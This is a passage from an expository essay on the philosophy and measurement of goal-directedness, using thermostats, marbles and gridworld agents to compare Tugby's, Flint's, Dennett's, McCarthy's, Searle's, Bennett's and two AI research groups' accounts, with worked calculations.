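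Tugby calls this the problem of failure. Under the theory, a system's goal is identified from its past successes, and here there are none. If success is no longer required, many different outcomes fit what the system did. Someone with another view of goals could say that the cat has one particular goal and observers cannot tell which. A theorist who equates the goal with the pattern of behaviour cannot say this, because when the pattern fits several outcomes, no further fact settles which one is the goal. The problem is worse when the system is searching for something that does not exist, such as an imaginary chemical element, because no feedback signal can come from it.

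The natural repair is to consider what the system *would* do. The cat's goal is to catch a mouse if it would have pursued and caught one had one appeared. Sommerhoff had already built such conditional statements into his definitions, and Nagel used them when discussing the kidneys. Tugby thinks they are the best defence of the theory, but doubts that they are enough.

His argument relies on a comparison with dispositions, such as fragility, which consist in a readiness to do something. Philosophers once hoped to define a live wire as one through which current would flow if a conductor touched it. C. B. Martin then imagined a device that cuts the power at the instant of contact. The wire is live until then, but it is false that current would flow if a conductor touched it. Similarly, suppose the cat's owner would offer it salmon as soon as a mouse appeared, and the cat would then forget the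 mouse. It is false that the cat would go after a mouse if one appeared, even though it had been waiting for one.

Following David Lewis's repair for dispositions, one can require the cat to keep the relevant internal properties while the mouse is out. This deals with the salmon, which changes what the cat wants, but not with interference from outside. Tugby borrows the example of a bird of prey that tries to kill but regularly only wounds, and supposes that the strange shadows of its prey confuse it. Nothing inside the bird changes, yet the conditionals would imply that its goal is to wound. The conditionals can also imply too many goals. The cat would go for a bowl of cream if one appeared, but that is not why it is crouching there.

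Adding "as long as no obstacle interferes" to the definition would not fix it, because nobody could list all the possible obstacles. If an obstacle is anything that prevents the outcome, the definition means only that the outcome would occur unless something stopped it. In *Teleology*, Tugby raises a deeper worry about what makes such conditionals true. If the cat would chase the mouse because its goal is to catch it, the goal explains why the conditional is true, and the theory still has not explained the goal.

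Tugby instead treats goal-directedness as a real property, a kind of power, that can't be reduced to behaviour or conditionals. A cube of salt has the power to dissolve, and that power is directed at dissolving even if the salt never touches water. Similarly, a complex system can have a power that works plastically and persistently, and its goal is what that power is directed at, whether or not the system gets there. Tugby counts thermostats as goal-directed, even one that stays switched off for ever. He does not claim to have ruled out every conditional analysis, and he recognises a problem for his own view. Someone might have the goal of accelerating a spaceship past the speed of light, but it is hard to see how anyone could have the power to do it.

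The argument works better for cats than for thermostats. An engineer can explain why the heater would come on if the room cooled by pointing to the sensor, the dial and the rule that connects them, without mentioning a goal. The same parts explain what happens when the thermostat fails to reach its target. On the −20 °C day the room never gets above 10 °C, but the controller still measures its error from the 20 °C set on the dial. The philosopher Fred Adams suggested in 1979 that the dial represents the target. Tugby doubts that something without a mind can literally represent anything. Perhaps it cannot, but the explanation needs only a physical setting that determines which error the loop acts on.

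Powers also may not identify the right goal here. The room has a power to return to 10 °C in extreme cold and a power to stay near 20 °C in milder weather. Tugby says that a system's goal comes from its "characteristic" powers, so identifying the goal depends mostly on deciding which powers are characteristic.

### Optimising systems

The theory has reappeared in AI safety under the name "optimisation", which here means pushing the world towards some particular set of states. In *Defining optimization*, an AI safety research group argues that powerful AI would be dangerous because it could strongly optimise its surroundings, and calls finding a definition one of its core research problems. The group lists "trivial optimization" among the difficult cases.

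In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defines an optimising system as a physical system that tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations, its basin of attraction, towards a much smaller set of target configurations, even when perturbed along the way. The breadth of the basin corresponds to plasticity, and recovery from perturbations corresponds to persistence. Flint relates the definition to dynamical systems theory, where the target set is called an attractor.

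One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still arrives at the same answer. Another is a team building a house, who will replace a wall that someone removes overnight. Billiard balls in motion are not an optimising system because a nudge to one changes where they all come to rest. A satellite is not one either, because a push leaves it in a new orbit with no tendency to return to the old one.

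Flint accepts that a ball in a valley is an optimising system, though a weak one, which is the consequence Nagel tried to avoid. If a robot makes sure that the ball reaches the bottom, the ball will get there despite more kinds of interference, because the robot can lift it over a wall that would have stopped it. Flint describes a continuous gradient of robustness between the ball alone and the ball with the robot. This gradient is close to Nagel's range of primary variations, and by itself it separates the marble from the thermostat only by degree.

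But robustness is one of three properties Flint assesses. Another is duality, the extent to which an observer can separate the part that does the optimising from the part it acts on. The robot is easy to tell apart from the ball, and the thermostat and its heater are easy to tell apart from the air in the room. A tree grows towards its full size and recovers from the loss of branches, but no one part of it does the optimising.

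The third property is retargetability, which a system has if a microscopic change could give it a different target and leave it just as robust. Altering a few memory registers could make a robot carry a vase to a different place. A microscopic change generally won't make a ball roll to a different part of a valley. A tree is in between, because giving its leaves a new shape would require changing the genetic code in all its cells.

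Flint does not apply this test to a thermostat, but the heated room passes it easily. Turning the dial up one degree raises the room's settling temperature by almost one degree, and the loop still resists disturbances as well as before. On a digital thermostat, this changes a few bits of memory. The marble's resting place, however, depends on the shape of the whole bowl, so moving it usually means reshaping or tilting the bowl.

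However, the small size of the change needed cannot be the only difference between the thermostat and the marble. If a dish is 20 centimetres across and only half a millimetre deep at its centre, lifting one edge by a millimetre moves the marble's resting place by 5 centimetres, but this does not give the dish a goal. The thermostat differs because its target is a separate setting that the controller compares with a measurement. That comparison depends on the same connection that someone could cut to leave the heater on a timer. Retargetability seems to be a useful sign of this arrangement, but not quite a definition of it.

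Ease of redirection is also a poor guide to sophistication, since a thermostat can be easier to redirect than a much more capable system. The trained policy that collected shields could find its way around a game, but it had no equivalent of the thermostat's dial. Redirecting it might require more training, or a search through its internal numbers for the ones that matter. For a related reason, Flint distinguishes optimising systems from goal-directed agents. He counts a tree as an optimising system but not as a goal-directed agent. The heated room is also an optimising system by his definition, but that doesn't settle whether it is an agent.

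## The intentional stance: treating a thermostat as if it had beliefs and desires

The philosopher Daniel Dennett judged whether a system has goals by whether an observer can predict what it will do next by treating it as wanting something. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes three strategies for predicting a system, which he calls stances.

A household thermostat switches the heating on at 19.5 °C and off at 20.5 °C. The room is at 20 °C and the heating is off when someone opens a window on a cold evening. An observer wants to know whether the heating will come on.

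An observer who takes the physical stance predicts the thermostat's behaviour from its materials and the laws of physics. Suppose the sensor is a strip of two metals bonded together. One metal shrinks more than the other as it cools, so the strip bends until it touches a contact and completes a circuit. Someone who knew the metals, the dimensions and the flow of cold air could calculate when that would happen. An observer who takes the design stance skips this calculation and assumes that the device works as its designers intended. This observer needs only the dial and the manual to predict that the heating will come on at 19.5 °C.

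An observer who takes the intentional stance treats the thermostat as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, and then predicts that it will act to get what it wants. For example, the observer assumes that the thermostat wants the room at about 20 °C and believes that the room has become too cold and that the heating will warm it, and so predicts that the thermostat will turn the heating on.

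Here the three predictions agree, but each stance has limits. The design stance covers only designed behaviour, and Dennett notes that predicting what an alarm clock does when full of liquid helium requires physics. The intentional stance fails when a system is not rational enough. For people, Dennett's rule is to attribute belief in every truth that is relevant to their interests and available from their experience, along with basic desires such as survival and comfort. The observer starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downwards.

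For Dennett, something has beliefs and desires if it is "a system whose behavior is reliably and voluminously predictable via the intentional strategy". It has a particular belief if the interpretation that best predicts its behavior includes that belief. The strategy predicts a thermostat's behavior reliably, but it predicts little beyond the heating going on or off. Dennett gives no figure for how much behavior must be predictable for a system to count as a believer.

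If the strategy never failed, the criterion would include everything. Dennett excludes the lectern in a lecture hall, even though we could correctly predict that it will stay where it is by supposing that it believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. Everyone already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and the beliefs and desires were chosen to fit, which is also why a stone fails.

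The marble in a bowl is harder to exclude. If it "wants" to be as low as possible, it should roll back to the bottom, and it does. But a marble in a dent halfway down the side stays there, so the observer has to add that it doesn't know about the lower place. Dennett tells a similar story about an electrician who said that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into a second-best path. Dennett accepts that the strategy works "at least a little bit" even for lightning.

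### Adding to the thermostat

Dennett first grants the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. He then removes most of their content, because a thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. It can believe only that some A is too F or too G, and that if it wants A to be more F it should do K. With a different sensor and output, the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its inner state is about a particular boiler only because someone connected it to that boiler.

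Now suppose an engineer gives the thermostat a kind of eye that can pick out huddled, shivering people, and an ear so that they can tell it how cold they are. The engineer also gives it enough knowledge of geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. Finally, the engineer gives it more tasks, such as choosing the boiler fuel, buying it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checking the weather stripping.

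Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do. The original mechanism would work in a water tank, but one that recognises shivering and buys fuel would be useless there. Its inner states could therefore be about fewer and fewer things, until only one interpretation fits in practice, though never in principle. Dennett says that the device then has beliefs about heat and about this particular room. People are at the far end of the same scale. A person would fail to notice being moved to another world only if that world were a near-perfect copy of this one.

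Dennett argues that "there is no magic moment" between a simple thermostat and a system that really represents its surroundings. He thinks they differ only in degree, but so greatly that understanding how a thermostat works helps very little in understanding how a person works.

The self-adjusting controller is hard to place on this scale. If someone moved it from the heater to a water tank, it could detect how strongly its commands changed the water level and reset its factor to suit. This makes it easier to transfer to another job, which suggests that its states are less specifically about any one thing than a fixed thermostat's. But Dennett also counts it in a system's favour if it changes its state to suit a new environment, which the self-adjusting controller does better. Being tied to one environment and being able to adapt to several are different properties, and a system can have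 more of one and less of the other.

The argument also concerns what a system's states represent more than what the system is trying to do. The simple thermostat and the one that buys fuel may have the same set point.

### McCarthy's three beliefs and one goal

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", had already defended ascribing beliefs to thermostats. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he argued that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict, repair or improve the machine.

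His main argument concerns a computer program whose complete text is available. In principle one could predict everything it does by simulating it, without mentioning beliefs. McCarthy gives six reasons for mentioning them anyway:

- Observers usually cannot see the program's current state directly, and what they can find out about it may be easiest to express as beliefs and goals.
- A simulation may run a billion times too slowly, or nobody may have the data about the program's surroundings that it needs.
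- Beliefs can support general statements about the program that no finite number of simulations would establish.
- People may understand a structure of beliefs and goals more easily than the program's text.
- That structure is probably close to what the designer had in mind, which makes faults easier to trace.
- A difference in beliefs may be the best way to express how two programs differ.

As McCarthy says, all six reasons come from limits on what observers can know and work out. They hardly apply to a simple thermostat, and he concedes that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to one to understand it. He uses the example because its simplicity shows what ascribing beliefs involves, and "partly as a provocation" to people who regard such talk as sloppy.

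McCarthy ascribes to an ordinary on-off thermostat three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes to it no beliefs about whether the heat is on, the weather, who won the battle of Waterloo, or its own beliefs. Nor does he think it understands the concept of "too cold", because the structure of the sentence "the room is too cold" belongs to the language of the people describing the thermostat.

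McCarthy also says that ascribed beliefs, taken as a set, should be as consistent as possible, change sensibly as new information arrives, and lead to actions that serve the ascribed goals. An observer should ascribe only as many beliefs as are needed to explain the behaviour, so a stone that never changes or does anything gets none. McCarthy finds it hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to cars, even though they are more complicated than thermostats.

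An example from McCarthy's own house shows both the use and the limits of the method. It was too hot upstairs, and the question was whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold there or the furnace thermostat wrongly believed that the water was cold. Neither thermostat was mistaken. A controller had tried to shut off the hot water, but a valve had stuck. The talk of beliefs gave McCarthy two sensible things to check, but the fault was mechanical, and a plumber found it. McCarthy adds that a more advanced system would know whether its actions had succeeded and would adapt when they failed. The self-adjusting controller does a little of this when it detects that its heater has weakened.

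### Searle's objection

John Searle thought that ascribing beliefs to thermostats made the word "belief" meaningless. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) is best known for a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows English rules for matching Chinese symbols. The person's answers are as good as a native speaker's, but the person understands none of them. Searle was arguing against the claim that running the right program is enough for having a mind. He took McCarthy's attribution of beliefs to thermostats as a sign of how far wrong that claim had gone.

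People often say that a door "knows" when to open or that a thermostat "perceives" a change in temperature. Searle's explanation is that people use tools to extend their own purposes, so they naturally describe tools as they describe themselves. He considers these descriptions metaphors that prove nothing. If they were literally true, a "hunk of metal on the wall" would have beliefs in the same sense as one's spouse and children, and so would the telephone and the light switch. On that view "the mind is everywhere", and a science of the mind can no longer explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers. For Searle, the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, and any theory that implies otherwise is false. He acknowledges that he asserts this without arguing for it.

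In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), McCarthy replied that Searle had misunderstood him and that he had never said all machines have beliefs. The sentence Searle quoted is about most machines "capable of problem solving performance", which excludes light switches. He thought beliefs were worth ascribing to a system only when they are the best way to express what someone knows about it, as they sometimes are for a thermostat. A parent can tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so it will turn off the furnace. This gives the child a correct prediction using concepts the child already has.

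McCarthy also compared the thermostat to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody would need a number system just to count empty sets and sets with one member, but a number system without 0 and 1 would be worse. In McCarthy's view, a theory of belief should likewise cover trivial cases such as the thermostat.

*True Believers* implies a different reply. Dennett thinks that trying to separate systems that really have beliefs from those that people merely treat as having them would either go on forever or end "by fiat". Searle's starting point looks like such a fiat. But Dennett concedes part of Searle's complaint when he remarks that thermostats reveal little about how people work.

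Searle lists the features a thermostat's beliefs would need to be real. A thermostat can arguably have some of them. Its "belief" that the room is too hot can be true or false, and the candle makes it false. But a thermostat can't be nervous, dogmatic, superstitious or hesitant about the temperature. Searle is right about thermostats if a belief needs the full range of these features, but McCarthy's three states qualify if a belief only needs to track a fact, sometimes wrongly, and guide action accordingly. Searle would add that the candle causes an error only by the standards of the people who use the thermostat, so the dispute depends partly on whether purposes given by a designer belong to the device.

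### Why Dennett denies that it is a convention

Searle also held that the line between the mental and the non-mental cannot be up to the observer, because an observer could then count people as mindless and hurricanes as having minds. Dennett agrees. An observer can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it yields good predictions is a matter of fact.

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a difficulty for the view that a system has beliefs only when nobody has a better way to predict it than by attributing beliefs to it. He imagined Martians so intelligent that people are as simple to them as thermostats are to engineers. These Martians can predict every human movement from physics alone, so on this view people have no beliefs from the Martians' point of view.

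Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing something. Suppose they predict each finger movement and each vibration of the voice as a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors. Countless other movements, by this broker or another, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. If the Martians don't see what these have in common, they have missed a real pattern. Dennett also imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. Both hear Mrs Gardner learn by telephone that her husband is bringing the boss home to dinner and will pick up some wine. The human predicts at once that within the hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one with a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction only by calculating the car's whole journey, including the braking that prevents a crash five miles away.

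Dennett (1991) argues in *Real Patterns* that a pattern is real if it allows data to be compressed into a description that is shorter than a full list and still supports predictions. One example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule about their neighbours. A "glider" is a group of five cells that reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four steps. Anyone who recognises a glider in an otherwise empty grid can predict that it will be 100 cells further along after 400 steps, without calculating what any cell does in between. The rule does not mention gliders, but the prediction is correct whoever makes it. In Dennett's view, beliefs and desires are real in the same way as gliders and centres of gravity.

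Dennett's position is a moderate kind of realism. He accepts that two interpretations of a person may predict equally well, and that there may then be no fact about which is right. Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how realist the account is, and proposes a stricter test based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having the pattern. If the pattern is really there, a short program should be able to do this. McCarthy's three beliefs would probably pass, because a short rule can translate the bend of the metal strip into "too cold", "OK" or "too hot". Dennett's position also differs from the thesis of Abel and colleagues that agency depends on an arbitrary prior choice of frame, because he holds that a description's success does not depend on who chooses it.

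The thermostat's behavior has a real pattern by Dennett's standard, because it can be described more briefly than by listing every data point. Over a 120-day winter, a log of its heating with one entry a minute has 172,800 entries. Given the room temperatures and whether the heating was on at the start, the whole log can be reproduced from the rule that the heating turns on at 19.5°C and off at 20.5°C. But that rule comes from the design stance, so it remains open whether describing the pattern as a goal adds anything.

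### What the stance adds to the design

The intentional stance treats the heated room's proportional controller as an agent that wants the room at 20 °C, believes its sensor and knows what the heater can do. The table compares how such an agent would behave with how the controller behaves.

| Situation | What the agent would do | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| The temperature outside falls from 5 to −5 °C | Turn up the heat | Raises the heater from 47% to 78% |
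| Someone holds a candle under the sensor | Turn down the heat, because the candle has fooled it | Lowers the heater's output |
| It stays at 5 °C outside | Run the heater at 50%, which holds the room at 20 °C | Stays at 47%, with the room at 19.06 °C |
| It is 5 °C outside and the heater has lost half its power | Run the heater at full power, which just holds 20 °C | Stops at 88%, with the room at 18.24 °C |

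The intentional stance gets the direction right in the first two rows but the outcome wrong in the last two. The design stance gets all four rows right because the controller's rule is its design.

A defender can repair the third row by adding a desire to save fuel. At a steady setting u, the heater keeps the room 30u degrees warmer than the street, so T = Tout + 30u. Suppose the agent wants to make the following total as small as possible:

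(20 − T)² + 60u²

The first term is the discomfort of being away from 20 °C and the second is the cost of the heat. The total is smallest where its derivative with respect to u, −60(20 − T) + 120u, is zero. This gives u = 0.5(20 − T), which is the controller's rule. As long as the heater is neither off nor at full power, the room therefore settles at the temperature where a rational agent willing to accept a little discomfort to save on heat would keep it, whatever the weather.

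But the only basis for attributing stinginess was the rule itself. Someone who already knew the design chose a desire to fit it, much as Dennett did with the lectern. The repair also fails in the fourth row. An agent that pays for the heat it actually gets would double the factor from 0.5 to 1 on learning that the heater had weakened, as the self-adjusting controller does. The plain controller doesn't, so to save the interpretation the observer has to add that it believes its heater is sound and never learns otherwise.

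For a simple thermostat, the intentional stance seems to add nothing to the design stance. We can say the thermostat has a goal in Dennett's sense, because the pattern is real and the prediction mostly works, but "goal" then means little more than what the device is designed to hold steady. Dennett says the strategy works on a simple thermostat because designers made the device easy to understand and control in this way. McCarthy went further in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), notes written before Dennett's essay was published, and suggested that the intentional stance might be just one kind of design stance.

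The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who places himself in Dennett's camp, wanted a rule that would exclude thermostats from the things said to have beliefs and desires. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (Bennett, 1993) proposes the "unity condition", under which attributing beliefs and desires is legitimate only if it brings together episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. One stimulus and one movement cover every case, so there is no reason to mention a desire for food. Another animal gets food in many ways and in response to many different sights and smells. These episodes have in common only that the animal could do something likely to bring it food, and did it. An observer who sees this can predict that the animal will go after a rabbit *somehow*,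 which couldn't be predicted from a list of triggers.

The simple thermostat fails Bennett's condition because one kind of reading always leads to one kind of command. McCarthy had pointed out that the three beliefs stay the same across thermostats that measure temperature in different ways, so ascribing them does unify different devices. But Bennett requires variety in what a single system does. Dennett's enriched thermostat might well have that variety, since shivering occupants, a complaint and a calendar could each lead it to run the boiler, order fuel or check the windows.

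Bennett allows that this is a matter of degree, but he thinks some things don't qualify at all. His condition is more useful than the intentional stance alone because it specifies what an observer should look for. The trained policy that kept picking up shields would fail the condition if the sight of a shield always triggered the same few movements towards it. The case that it wants shields would be stronger if it also opened doors, took detours and moved obstacles to reach shields it could not yet see. Laurent Orseau and colleagues later developed a way to calculate whether a goal or a mere rule better predicts what a system does.

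## Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Two groups of AI researchers have turned Dennett's criterion into a calculation. Each takes a record of what a system observed and did, and works out how probable those actions would be if the system were pursuing a goal. Because that probability means little on its own, both groups compare it with a baseline. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) use the probability of the same actions if the system were following simple rules of the form "in this situation, do that". In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) use the probability if the actions were chosen at random.

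### Device or agent

Orseau and colleagues call a system a device when an observer describes it by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent when the observer describes it by a goal. An observer can describe any system either way, so the question is which description better predicts the system's behaviour.

The observer draws up a list of possible devices and a list of possible agents. Every entry assigns a probability to each action the system might take next. Multiplying these probabilities along the record gives the probability of the whole record under that entry, and a weighted average over a list gives its probability under "device" or "agent" in general. If the observer starts out thinking the two equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

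P(agent | behaviour) = A/(A + D)

where A is the probability of the record under the list of agents and D is its probability under the list of devices. The agents on the list can make mistakes. Each has an error rate, the chance that it does something other than the best thing for its goal, and the observer averages over all error rates from 0 to 1.

Orseau and colleagues tried this in a gridworld, a simulated floor of square cells. A triangle moves up, down, left or right among walls and four coloured balloons. Modelled as a device, it senses only what is in the cell ahead (a wall, nothing or one of the four balloons) and remembers its last move, which makes 24 possible situations. A rule assigns one of the four moves to each situation, so there are about 280 trillion possible rules. The list of agents has only four entries, one for each balloon that could be the triangle's goal.

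The table gives each result as a negative log likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability. A lower number means a better prediction, and a difference of 1 means that the description with the lower number makes the record about 2.7 times as probable as the other does.

| What the triangle does | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
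| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Follows the walls, turning when one blocks its way | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Heads for one balloon, then turns towards another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, narrowly |

The difference of 6.85 for the straight walk means odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The slow walk also counts as an agent's, because the balloon is so hard to reach that even a clumsy route to it is better evidence of a goal than of a rule.

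The other rows show how much the results depend on what the two lists contain. The list of agents contains only balloon-seekers, so the calculation never considers the possibility that the wall-following triangle wants to avoid walls. In the fifth row, Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals. Without that allowance, the agent figure rises to 92.1 and the same walk looks like a device's. In the last row, guessing each of the four moves with equal probability would score 138.6, a better score than either description gets. The calculation still gives a 92% probability that the random walker is a device, because it compares the two descriptions only with each other.

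### Why the thermostat is a close call

Orseau and colleagues describe a thermostat as on a "knife edge", though they did not run the calculation on one. An observer can describe the thermostat as a device ("if the temperature is below the setting, start heating") or as an agent ("keep the temperature close to the setting"), and the two descriptions are about equally simple.

A simplified version of the calculation shows how close the result is. Suppose a thermostat has two possible readings, cold and warm, and two possible commands, on and off. It can then follow one of four rules: heat when it is cold, heat when it is warm, always heat or never heat. The observer also considers three possible goals: to keep the room near the set point, to make it as warm as possible or to make it as cold as possible. If neither devices nor agents make mistakes, a thermostat that switches correctly fits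 only one rule and one goal, so its record has probability 1/4 under "device" and 1/3 under "agent". If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the probability of an agent is 4/7, or 57%. Adding a fourth goal, to keep the room as far from the set point as possible, lowers it to 50%.

Watching for longer does not show whether the rule or the goal is the better description, because the right rule and the right goal prescribe the same command in both situations. In the gridworld, the goal of reaching a balloon determines the best move from every cell, while a rule needs a separate entry for each situation. A goal therefore becomes the better description as the number of situations grows, which is close to what Bennett's unity condition requires. Dennett's thermostat that orders fuel and checks the windows would then be less of a borderline case and closer to an agent.

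A system does not have to plan to count as an agent in this sense. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. The network can choose strong moves from the current position without searching ahead. A mechanical description would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at the game of go" is short and predicts well. The thermostat also only reacts, but it is near the boundary of agency because its rule is so short that describing its goal instead is no shorter.

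The result therefore depends on how an observer measures shortness. In principle, the list of devices could include every possible computer program, with longer programs getting less weight. Some of those programs plan towards goals, so the agent description could never score better than the device description by more than a fixed amount, however long the record. Orseau and colleagues also consider penalising slow programs, since planning takes time. But the agent description would not be penalised for its planning time, so everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest penalising complicated goals more heavily. They call the final figure a subjective probability because it depends on the observer's biases and background knowledge.

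### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues produce a score instead of choosing between two categories. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, applies to a decision and a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to better outcomes. A decision is goal-directed to the extent that one can predict it better than chance by assuming it optimises that utility function.

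The running example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with a piece of cheese equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse sees where the cheese is and moves left or right. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time.

The observer needs a model of how a mouse that wants cheese would behave if it were less than perfect. Many policies would get the cheese equally often, and MacDermott and colleagues choose the most random of them, so as not to build in any other assumption about the mouse. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name.) For a single decision, the model gives action d in situation s the probability

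P(d | s) = exp(βU(d, s)) / Σ exp(βU(d′, s))

where U is the expected utility and the sum runs over all the available actions d′. The number β represents competence. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it chooses the better action more and more reliably.

The observer then picks the β that best predicts what the mouse does. For this mouse it is ln 2, because exp(ln 2) is 2 and exp(−ln 2) is 0.5, and 2/(2 + 0.5) is 0.8. The average log probability that the model gives to the mouse's actual moves is

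0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50

A coin toss would give ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19, in units called nats. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable and scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two actions.

Doubling all the utilities leaves the score unchanged. Random behaviour scores zero, and so does any behaviour if it cannot affect the outcome in question. Scores add up over successive decisions, so a long task can produce a much higher total than a short one. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that the behaviour is goal-directed rather than random.

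A mouse that always runs *away* from the cheese also scores 0.69, because consistent failure is as unlikely to be an accident as consistent success. MacDermott and colleagues note that anyone who dislikes this can make the score negative for behaviour that does worse than chance.

### Scoring a thermostat

The thermostat's decision has the same form as the mouse's. Suppose an on-off thermostat decides at regular intervals whether to heat, and the room is too cold at half of these moments and too warm at the rest. A command that moves the room towards the set point is worth +1 and any other command −1. A thermostat that always switches correctly then scores 0.69 per decision, the same as the perfect mouse. If its sensor is right only 90% of the time, the average log probability is 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 = −0.33, and the score falls to 0.37. A heater that is stuck on scores 0 because it is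 correct half the time, which is no better than chance.

These scores change when the conditions or the proposed goal change:

| Device | Near the set point, room cold half the time | Near the set point, room always cold | As warm as possible, room cold half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect thermostat | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Thermostat with a sensor right 90% of the time | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Heater stuck on | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
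| Thermostat wired backwards | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Heater switched by coin toss | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a room that is always cold, the stuck heater scores the same as a perfect thermostat, because both heat all the time and heating is always right. The score depends only on behaviour in the conditions that occur, so it does not reflect that the thermostat would switch off in a warm room. A thermostat wired backwards, which heats when the room is warm, scores as well as a working one unless the observer gives its score a negative sign.

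The marble passes this test too. Suppose someone releases it on the left or right side of the bowl equally often, and the observer treats the direction in which it rolls as a decision. If moving towards the bottom is worth +1 and moving away −1, the marble always rolls the better way and scores 0.69. The definition allows this because the observer chooses which variables count as decisions. Having no alternative does not disqualify the marble, since a working thermostat in a cold room has none either. A better objection is that only the thermostat has a sensing connection that someone could cut, but the score does not depend on how the two are built. The measure therefore faces the equilibrium problem that Bedau posed for Nagel.

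The measure also tends to favour nearer goals over distant ones. Suppose the heater affects the occupants' comfort only through the room's temperature. A theorem by MacDermott and colleagues implies that, if the observer considers every possible utility function over temperature and every one over comfort, the thermostat must score at least as high for temperature as for comfort. Behaviour alone therefore gives no reason to think that the thermostat aims at comfort and controls temperature as a means. The theorem also implies that an agent that is goal-directed about next week must look goal-directed about tomorrow, so observers need not wait until next week to find evidence.

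### Tests on a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. On each move, wind has a 30% chance of carrying the agent one square further up than intended. The goal square is worth 10 points, each cliff square −10 and every other square −1.

They scored each policy in two ways. The first score measured how well the points just described predicted the policy. For the second, they used a small neural network to search for the utility function over the squares that best predicted the policy, as an observer who didn't know the goal would have to do.

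In one experiment, the policies mixed the best moves with random ones. Both scores fell towards zero as the random moves became more common:

| Share of random moves | Score for the actual points | Score for the best goal the network found |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 0.003 | 0.10 |

With 10% random moves, the goal found by the network predicted the behaviour far better than the goal the policy was built to pursue, so the goal that best predicts a system is not always the one it was given. This is probably because of how the measure models mistakes. It treats an imperfect agent as one that avoids the mistakes that lose the most utility, but these policies were as likely to make a random move beside the cliff as anywhere else. A different utility function can fit that pattern better.

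The other experiment made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four along the top row and down the last column. The best policy's score for the actual points fell from 37.8 with one square to 21.4 with two and 16.8 with three, then rose to 18.9 with four. MacDermott and colleagues explain that doing well is weaker evidence of a goal when many policies would do well. The score for the best goal the network found stayed between 32 and 36, because the policy kept heading for the nearest goal squares and so looked strongly directed at them. Similarly, a thermostat that holds a room at 20 °C gives little evidence of a goal of keeping it between 5 and 35 °C, which many devices would achieve, but much more evidence of a goal of keeping it near 20 °C.

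With a single goal square, the network's score was 34.3, lower than the 37.8 for the actual points. The best-fitting goal should score at least as high as any other goal, but the search can miss it, so in general the search gives only a lower bound on the best goal's score.

MacDermott and colleagues list several limitations of the score. Computing it requires the ability to run different policies in the system's surroundings, so a record of past behaviour is not enough, and the computation may be infeasible for large systems. The result also depends heavily on which variables the observer considers. Any policy that always responds to a given situation in the same way gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so a heater that is stuck on gets the maximum score for the goal of being on. For this reason, they think scoring a language model by the text it produces would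 reveal little. The score can also be misleadingly low if the system pursues something the observer didn't measure. Finally, the maximum possible score rises with the number of options, from 0.69 for a choice between on and off to 4.6 for a choice among 100 power settings, although having more settings doesn't obviously make a heater more purposeful.

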